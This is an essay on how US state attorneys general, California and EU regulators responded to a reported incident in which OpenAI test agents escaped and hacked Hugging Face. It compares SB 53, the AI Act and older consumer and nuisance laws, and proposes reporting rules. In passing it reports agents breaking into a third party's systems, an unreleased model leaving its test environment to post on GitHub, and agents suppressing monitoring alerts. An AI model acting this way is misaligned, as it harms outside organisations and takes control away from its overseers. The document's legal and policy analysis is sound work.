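### The inquiry led by Iowa and the October suits

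On August 3, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and 14 others wrote to Sam Altman that his company might have broken state and federal law (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They mentioned consumer protection and data privacy but cited no particular provision. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers, and stop tests of this kind until it showed that it could run them safely.

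An attorney general can't ban a test by letter, so the request to stop had no legal force. But a court can penalize a company for destroying evidence it was warned to keep, which gave the request about records some force. Three weeks later one of the signers, Alabama's Steve Marshall, sent OpenAI a subpoena. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that he wanted to know whether the company's failure to keep its products safe had violated the state's consumer protection laws. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report.

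Iowa, Arkansas and Montana signed the letter and were among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and its advice to adults. The states also allege that OpenAI hid the escapes from consumers.

In their August letter, the attorneys general criticized OpenAI for not knowing that its agents had escaped until after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI, which weakens the accusation of hiding. OpenAI couldn't have hidden the escape before it knew about it, and it announced the hack within a week of Hugging Face's announcement. The states have a better argument about the spring. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, and if it also knew about the German website then, it kept quiet about the website for about four months while it sold agents to businesses.

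### California's attorney general sues under older law

Bonta's office can use both old and new laws, so it is the best test in the episode of which kind enforcers reach for first. He opened a formal investigation in early September, according to Shopifreaks' summary of a Politico report, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta said he was also watching whether the industry complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights laws, all of which are older. At the end of September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

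California sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main claims, that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive and that the company is a public nuisance, meaning it unreasonably endangers the public. The state wants the profits from the risky practices and a court order that changes how OpenAI works. None of the claims reported so far rests on SB 53.

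Bonta did have a relevant provision in SB 53, apart from its incident rules. The statute forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they manage it, which is close to what he accuses OpenAI of. There are several reasons to prefer the older law:

- Under SB 53 the state would have to tie each statement to a risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. A general claim that testing is secure might not qualify.
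- The Assembly's late amendments also exempted statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.
- SB 53 provides for penalties, while Bonta mainly wants an order.

Public nuisance law also helps with dangers that have not yet hurt any customer, which consumer law handles badly. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order that made former sellers of lead paint pay to remove it from older homes, so that children would not be poisoned later. Bonta can argue by analogy that the court should deal with unsafe testing before the next escape does real damage. The analogy is loose because the paint was still on the walls, while the Hugging Face attack is over, which is probably why the state stresses what came after the attack. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later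 OpenAI paper on how much harder more capable models are to supervise. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. His objection has some merit, since no state appears to have sued Anthropic or Meta over their escapes. Much of the state's public evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, so other developers may conclude that publishing such reports makes them more likely to be sued. Mandatory reporting would remove most of this disincentive, because failing to report would also be an offence.

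SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. California's unfair competition law covers any "unlawful" business practice, so the state can base a claim on a breach of another statute. If Bonta came to agree with the Midas Project about the missing tiers, he could bring that claim under the older law, which offers more remedies.

### Speed, information, fit and results

| Law | First known official step | Information obtained | Fit with the escapes | Position in early December 2026 |
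|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | August 10: state says no report was due | No mandatory report | Poor for the hack, good for the missing risk tiers | No known case |
| EU AI Act | July 31: Commission confirms talks | Private briefings; formal requests to unnamed developers | Good on the danger, disputed for models in testing | Investigation, no announced decision |
| Consumer law in the eight states | August 3: letter from 15 attorneys general | Order to nobody, but a demand to keep records; subpoena from Alabama | Fair for statements, awkward for the hack itself | Eight lawsuits, no known ruling |
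| California's nuisance and consumer law | Early September: formal investigation | Subpoena at the end of September | Broad, but new for AI testing | Lawsuit, no known ruling |

The enforcers using older laws reached court first. The eight states sued 85 days after OpenAI's announcement, and California sued 118 days after it. The 85 days understate how long a consumer-law case takes to bring, because the states had been preparing a case about children and chatbots since at least June and could add the escapes to it. California's suit is about the escapes alone, so 118 days is a fairer measure. That is still much faster than the states' case against Meta, which took about two years to go from investigation to lawsuit.

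The old and new laws differ in how enforcers get information. The Commission learned of the incidents before the public did, and since August it has been able to fine a developer for a misleading answer. A state subpoena can be just as compulsory, but a state office has to open an investigation before issuing one. None of the laws seems to have brought out the main facts, which came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own posts, a review whose limits OpenAI set, and reporters.

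Neither the old laws nor the new ones fit the hack easily. SB 53 names loss of control, but the hack did not meet its conditions. The AI Act also covers loss of control and cyberattacks, but may not cover them in a laboratory. Consumer law has no such conditions, but the states have to present a hack on one company as a lie told to another company's customers.

The older law that most obviously fits the facts is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorized access to computers a crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did, it would likely have violated that law. But the offence depends on what a person knew and intended, and it seems nobody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face, so there is no obvious hacker to charge. No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone. British prosecutors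 faced the opposite problem in the Prestel case of the 1980s, when they had two hackers but no law against hacking.

California's choice therefore does not establish a habit of reaching for old laws. Bonta had an AI-specific statute and, as far as is known, did not use it. But his office may have judged, as the emergency office did, that the incident rules did not fit, and found that older laws offered better remedies for the rest. His handling of the Midas complaint will be better evidence of his preference, because the AI-specific law fits that complaint well. If he leaves it alone for a year or two while he pursues OpenAI under general law, weak fit would not be a good explanation.

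One episode doesn't support much more than this conclusion, because the outcome depended on chance. If the attack had come in September instead of July, the AI Office could have demanded answers from the first day. If the agents had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report to California within 15 days, and SB 53 would have looked like the better law. The nine American suits also aren't nine independent judgments about which law works best, since eight of the offices worked together and had a common target. A judge may still throw out the nuisance claim or decide that testing has nothing to do with consumers, in which case the enforcers who moved fastest will have gained the least.

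### OpenAI's request and the argument over SB 1047

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company was the first major developer to do so. OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also asks for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

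According to Constantin, OpenAI would define incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That covers the Hugging Face incident. It would probably not cover another that OpenAI disclosed the same week in July, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, because the post revealed no third party's secrets. Nor would it cover agents that switch off monitoring inside OpenAI, though that may be a better warning of serious trouble than a stolen answer key.

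Supporters of SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill, think California should have had stronger rules in place before the incident. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener then wrote SB 53 as a compromise. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that mandatory audits and a duty to take further measures against loss of control could have begun by now. An unnamed former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto delayed the state by about two years.

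Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who had urged the veto, did not regret it and said that regulation belongs at the federal level.

The text of Wiener's bill supports him on reporting, though he was running for Congress when he said this and has an interest in being proved right. SB 1047 defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this clearly raised the risk of mass harm, even if nobody had been injured. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had risen. The claim about audits is more speculative, because an auditor who visits once a year might easily miss a test that goes wrong over a few weeks. SB 1047 would also have given developers 72 hours to notify the attorney general, who can sue, whereas under SB 53 they report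 to an emergency office that cannot.

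## How to write rules for advanced AI that enforcers will use

In November 2026 California's attorney general could have tried an AI-specific law against OpenAI, but he apparently relied only on older laws. Legislators who want enforcers to use the next AI statute can learn from a 1990s dispute among lawyers about the internet.

### The law of the horse

In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on internet law that the subject was hardly worth teaching. He recalled that a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school had been proud that it offered no course on "the law of the horse." Courts decide many cases about horse sales, racing, injuries and veterinary care. Easterbrook argued that students who learn contract and injury law can handle all of these, and that they would miss the underlying principles if they only collected horse cases. He also thought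 legislators were especially likely to make mistakes about fast-changing technology.

The states' suits against OpenAI support his view fairly well. The lawyers who wrote them needed to know what makes a statement misleading but needed almost no law about chatbots.

Lawrence Lessig, then a Harvard law professor, replied in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1999. One of his examples was pornography. A ban on selling it to children works tolerably well in shops, where the shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. The same ban did much less online, where sellers couldn't see their customers. Lessig concluded that a technology's design limits what people can do, much as law, prices and social norms do, and that legislators sometimes have to regulate the design.

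Arizona faces the same problem 27 years later in its complaint about ChatGPT's weak age checks. Under consumer law, the state can hold OpenAI liable for the design only by proving an injury that users could not avoid. If Arizona had a statute requiring age checks, it would only have to show that OpenAI didn't have them.

### How often the conduct recurs

Neither professor offered a way to decide which harms deserve their own rule. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, had suggested one in 1992. He distinguished rules from standards by when officials decide what the law means. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, because legislators decide how fast is too fast before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a judge decides that afterwards. The ban on unfair practices in Section 5 is also a standard.

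A rule takes more work to write than a standard because somebody has to study the problem first, but a standard takes more work to use because people have to guess what a judge would think and judges have to work out what it requires in each case. Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that happens often and standards suit conduct that happens rarely.

Suppose a rule costs $3 million to write and $20,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $300,000 to write and $80,000 per case. The two cost the same at 45 cases. With 200 cases, the rule costs $7 million and the standard $16.3 million, but with five cases, the rule costs $3.1 million and the standard only $700,000. These figures are invented and leave out what companies pay for legal advice, which would shift the comparison toward the rule.

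Several chatbot harms clearly pass this test. Chatbots that claim to be licensed doctors, or that hold sexual conversations with children, do much the same thing thousands of times. Legislators seem to have noticed. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The New Frontier* that the AI bills states considered in 2025 typically addressed one or two kinds of harm each. Bad medical advice is also common, but a standard is better there because the advice differs every time and no legislator could list the wrong answers in advance.

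Kaplow added that a standard can turn into a rule once a court has applied it, because later judges follow the ruling. Lawmakers would lose little by leaving AI harms to consumer law if courts clarified it this way, but the FTC and the states settle most of their cases, so the standard stays as vague as it was.

Catastrophes are the hard case. Nobody can predict which of many possible disasters a model might contribute to, so Kaplow's test seems to recommend a broad duty of care that judges apply after harm occurs. But if a disaster has thousands of victims, the company may be unable to compensate them, and a clear ruling would come too late to help.

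Catastrophes are rare, but developers regularly make decisions that could lead to one when they train, test, secure and release models. OpenAI alone had three releases between June and September 2026. Ten developers with four releases a year would make 40 release decisions annually, which is close to the break-even point in the example. A rule about what to record and report could stay the same for years. A rule that named particular tests might need rewriting every year, in which case it would apply to too few cases to justify the work of writing it. So legislators should probably write firm rules for reporting and a looser standard for how safe models must be.

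### Treating a breach as an unfair practice

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

Congress gave enforcement to the FTC instead of creating a new agency. The law treats a platform that breaks the removal duty as having violated an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. FTC lawyers can therefore use their familiar document demands, and they don't have to show that anyone was misled or that the harm outweighed the benefits. They can also seek about $53,000 for each knowing violation, even on a platform's first offense, which Section 5 alone doesn't allow. A platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could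 owe up to $53 million. Congress had used the same approach in the children's privacy statute that led to the FTC's payment from WW.

The duty would also apply to a real photograph, so in substance this is an older kind of law, though AI fakes helped it pass. The same technique would work for an AI-specific duty. Colorado's 2024 AI Act used it by making a breach a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer statute, but the state replaced the act before it took effect.

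Civil liberties groups object to the 48-hour limit. Under the act, a platform may face a large penalty for keeping an unlawful picture but none for removing a lawful one, so it will tend to remove anything somebody complains about. Legislators could fix this fault in the removal duty without giving up the enforcement method.

A more serious objection for frontier AI is that state attorneys general cannot enforce the removal duty, so enforcement depends on the FTC. A new majority there can lose interest, as one did with the Rytr order, and its staff know advertising much better than model security. A legislature that borrows a consumer agency's powers should also let a second enforcer sue.

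### Duties that create evidence

An enforcer can compare a published safety plan with what the company did. SB 53 follows this approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify." Governor Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047.

In a Carnegie Endowment study, Ziosi and twelve co-authors argue that legislators should first pass a law that produces information, mainly because acting early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Since then, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are a reason to read the study's confidence in company-written plans with some care, though the study also says that California must strengthen its means of evaluating models.

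John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a think tank that usually favors light regulation. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, which is Kaplow's problem of rules going out of date.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep to their plans, and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough." The first well-known complaint under the safety-plan rules came from an outside group, the Midas Project, which had compared OpenAI's documents with the company's promises.

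A company also writes the plan that the state will hold it to. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. If a law punishes companies only for breaking their own commitments, they have a reason to commit to less. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, similarly criticizes EU legislators for leaving important tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight.

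Illinois answered part of this objection when it required large developers to have an independent party audit their safety practices. Whether that works will depend on details that New York City got wrong in Local Law 144, which let employers hire their own auditors and keep bad results private. An audit law should give the auditor access to internal records and require that all findings go to the enforcer. It should also set a minimum standard for safety plans, because an auditor who can only confirm that a company followed a weak plan will produce a clean report about a dangerous model.

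### Reporting triggers

SB 53 did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face, largely because most of its triggers depend on injury or damage. EU law has a similar weakness. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the binding reporting duty on developers of the most powerful models depends on the Act's definition of a "serious incident." The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also refers to an AI system, whereas the duty falls on developers of models.

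The institute also points to a 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a breach of an Australian government health portal the same year. OpenAI did not report the first to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. The institute blames this at least partly on legal uncertainty and wants the Commission to read the definition according to its purpose. An enforcer could do that without new legislation, but a company facing a fine would contest it.

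Air safety law has a better model. American operators must notify investigators immediately of an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, even if everybody lands safely. The list names events that often come before a crash, so nobody has to estimate how bad things might have been. A comparable list for AI might include:

- an agent that enters a computer system without the owner's permission;
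- an agent that switches off or evades the company's monitoring;
- the loss or theft of a model's weights.

A reporting duty would have to apply from the start of training, whether or not the developer ever sells the model. Otherwise a developer could keep its most capable system for internal use and report nothing about it.

OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would cover only breaches of another organization's security. The list above is broader, and the strongest argument against it is the number of reports it would generate. If ten developers each reported 50 minor events a month, the state would receive 6,000 reports a year. Three analysts who each handled two a day could read about 1,300 of them. Ziosi and co-authors treat how to sort incident reports as one of the main decisions California has to make. A simple solution would be to require prompt reports of serious events and a quarterly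 summary of the rest.

Companies might also look less hard for problems if everything they find goes to the state. American pilots have a similar incentive, and the aviation authority generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot files a safety report within ten days. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) likewise recommends well-structured disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers. For AI developers, a waiver should cover only the reported event, not false statements to customers about it. Otherwise, companies could file a report to escape a consumer protection case.

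California has one built-in way to update its law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the state's Department of Technology can recommend changes to key definitions, such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer." Those two definitions determine which models and companies the law covers. The legislature would have to amend the statute to change what counts as an incident.

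### Penalties that grow with the company

The EU sets its maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the vetoed SB 1047 set the maximum at 10% of what the computing power to train the model would cost, and 30% for a repeat violation.

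Whether a penalty is based on sales or computing cost matters for a developer that spends heavily and sells little. Suppose a company has $10 million in sales and spent $1 billion on computing power for one model. Under the AI Act, its maximum fine would be €15 million, since that is higher than 3 percent of its sales ($300,000). Under SB 1047, the maximum would have been $100 million. Computing cost is a better guide than sales to how powerful the model is, although a penalty based on it would be unfair to a company that trained wastefully.

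Higher maximum penalties do not guarantee more enforcement. Texas's biometric law allowed penalties of $25,000 per violation, but the state did not use them for nearly 13 years. Large potential fines also give companies more reason to appeal, as Ireland's data protection authority has learned. Legislators should scale the penalty, because $1 million is too little to influence the largest developers, but an enforcer who wants safer testing will get more from the power to order changes. SB 53 does not grant that power, which seems to be one reason California's attorney general chose public nuisance and consumer law.

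### Money and technical staff

New York City gave its consumer agency no new resources to enforce Local Law 144. The EU did better with the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms pay the European Commission a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for the cost of supervising them.

Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions against them because the Commission had set out its method for calculating the fee in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the fees stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected this. For AI, the more important defect is that the cap depends on net income, so a developer that reports a loss would owe nothing, however much work it caused the regulator. A legislature could base the fee on computing power instead.

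Critics of such fees say an agency will go easy on the companies that fund it. The risk is real where companies can choose their supervisor, but smaller where the statute sets who pays and how much. The alternative is yearly budgets, which a later government can cut without repealing any law.

Small states might do better to share safety reports and technical staff. New York placed the oversight office for its frontier AI law inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already run. One good technical team could then serve several attorneys general, and the states would not need a new computer system or law.

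### Keeping older laws alive beside the new one

A savings clause is a sentence in a new statute that preserves other laws. The AI Act has several, which keep the GDPR and EU consumer law applicable to AI. Without such a clause, a company could argue that legislators meant the detailed new law to replace the general one.

Companies complain that they then answer to two authorities for one mistake. Kutscher (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describes the Act as entering a field where other public and private bodies already have powers and expertise, and she warns that each new EU framework makes national administration more complex. Requiring authorities to consult each other and to count earlier fines when setting their own would address most of the complaint about double punishment.

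If enforcers can keep using familiar laws, they may never learn the new one, but it can still be useful. A safety plan or incident report that a company files under the new law can become evidence in a deception case under the old one. Legislators can accidentally prevent this. Under the recitals of the EU's 2026 amendment, officials may use information from a Digital Services Act case in an AI Act case only if the company agrees. A statute meant to support older laws should expressly let enforcers share the information they receive.

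### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms.

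| Point | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes, including a state hotline |
| New oversight office | No | Yes | No |
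| City and county rules on frontier AI | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares provisions on audits, whistleblowers and local rules. Illinois employees can report anonymously through an internal channel, and the company must send them monthly updates.

New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, far less than the EU's percentage-based fines. But unlike California, New York has a permanent office whose job is to understand AI companies.

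George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three states coordinated their laws, with California supplying transparency, New York the oversight office and Illinois the audits. It also thinks the laws together move American law toward something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The comparison is fair for model developers, but the state laws have no equivalent of the EU's bans or its rules for software used in hiring. They also lack the European Commission's power to keep a model off the market.

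All three laws focus on the most severe harms and define them in much the same way, so the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in California probably exists in New York and Illinois too. If the states had written different triggers, one might have covered the attack. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* praises states as laboratories for different approaches, but three laws with such similar definitions of an incident test only one approach. OpenAI likes the uniformity and calls it "reverse federalism," meaning that matching state laws become a national standard without Congress. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, so only California's has had a full year of use.

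### Whether existing law is enough

Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, argued as a commissioner in 2024 that comprehensive AI regulation would be foolish so early in a technological revolution. For now, he wrote, enforcers should apply existing laws to illegal conduct involving AI just as they would to any other illegal conduct. The legal publisher JD Supra reports that federal agencies increasingly take this approach.

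Ferguson's argument has good support in cases like Pieces Technologies or DoNotPay, where a company made claims about its product that it couldn't back up. It also agrees with Easterbrook's warning about legislators' mistakes. Howell's *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) adds that managing risk in every industry that uses AI matters as much as managing frontier models, since developers can't do it alone. A new AI agency would have to learn what a dangerous dose is, which a hospital regulator already knows.

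The EU once took a similar position. Smuha recounts that the Commission resisted calls for AI laws in 2018, when the GDPR had just taken effect. Officials believed the GDPR would guard against the risks of AI, and it would have been awkward to call a new law outdated. The Commission appointed 52 experts, about half of them from industry, to write voluntary ethics guidelines. In June 2019 the same group recommended new legal safeguards, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. The GDPR has nevertheless remained the main tool against AI companies in Europe.

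Supporters of dedicated rules first argue that consumer and injury law mostly apply after somebody has lied or been hurt. A developer that trains a dangerous model in secret may not have lied to or hurt anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Must Pass a New Federal Law on AI Governance*, say that many Americans don't trust AI and that only quick action by Congress can restore that trust. Enforcers can sometimes use older law early, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT in 2023. But it could do so because OpenAI had mishandled personal data, and a dangerous model may involve no such breach.

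The federal government has not relied on existing law alone either. In June 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration in effect limited Anthropic's rollout of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Officials who can stop a release informally may feel less need for a statute, but companies can't predict what those officials will object to, and no outsider can check whether they treat competitors alike.

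People with quite different politics support combining the two kinds of law. Ziosi et al. see SB 53 as a critical first step. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees room for a light federal law, because anything heavier would face a presidential veto. The main disagreement is over how much to add. A modest duty to report and keep records would help enforcers under any of these views, since even someone who thinks Section 5 is sufficient needs to know what happened before using it. A duty to prove that a model is safe before release is much more contentious, because there is no agreed test for it.

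### What a federal override would remove

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, according to ML Strategies' *AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* (2026). Since then the administration has tried to get a similar result without legislation.

| Step | What it would displace | What it would leave |
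|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly; it set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened some broadband funds | All state laws, until a court rules |
| Draft bill, June 2026 | For three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | State laws on what happens at or after deployment |
| FTC's proposed statement, July 2026 | State AI laws that, in the FTC's view, conflict with federal law | Other state laws |
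| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, state purchasing rules |
| Proposed rewrite, November 2026 | State laws weaker than the federal one | State laws that protect people more |

The executive order has achieved less than it promised. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, but K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) found that important parts of the plan were stalled in May. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) points out that the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 created no duties.

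Pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling, though. Colorado rewrote its AI Act in May while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. EPIC also argues that the FTC has no authority to override state law with a policy statement. Such a statement doesn't bind a court, but a company could still cite the FTC's reasoning when asking a judge to block a state law.

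A statute would be much more powerful. The June draft would have barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model," according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. That wording would probably have suspended most of SB 53 and its counterparts. It would also have overridden a California law that makes AI companies summarize their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Opponents included Democrats and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman who called preemption a "non-starter."

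The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower, but it would bar states from imposing "new" obligations in the three areas that the California, New York and Illinois laws regulate. A court would have to decide whether the word "new" spares statutes already in force. If it does, California could keep SB 53 but might be unable to fix its reporting triggers.

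Trahan's November 19 rewrite would set a national minimum and let stronger state laws stand, which she calls "floor preemption." That standard would be hard to apply to a state law that is stronger in one respect and weaker in another. For example, the federal law might require reports within 72 hours but only after an injury, while a state law requires them within 15 days for any escape. A judge might compare the two laws as a whole or provision by provision, and the state's wider trigger might survive only if the judge compared them by provision. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying the method in the bill.

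The act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House under Democratic control. Broadband Breakfast expects the leading bill to return in a form that protects stronger state rules, but President Trump could veto it.

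Both bills would leave general consumer protection law in place, so the eight states' claims about ChatGPT's advertising should survive either one. State attorneys general would lose some or all of their AI-specific laws and would rely on older law even more than they do now. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack also rests on general law, but it is less secure because the state wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI could argue that such an order would in effect impose a new obligation on a developer, and the outcome would depend on how broadly a judge read the savings clause.
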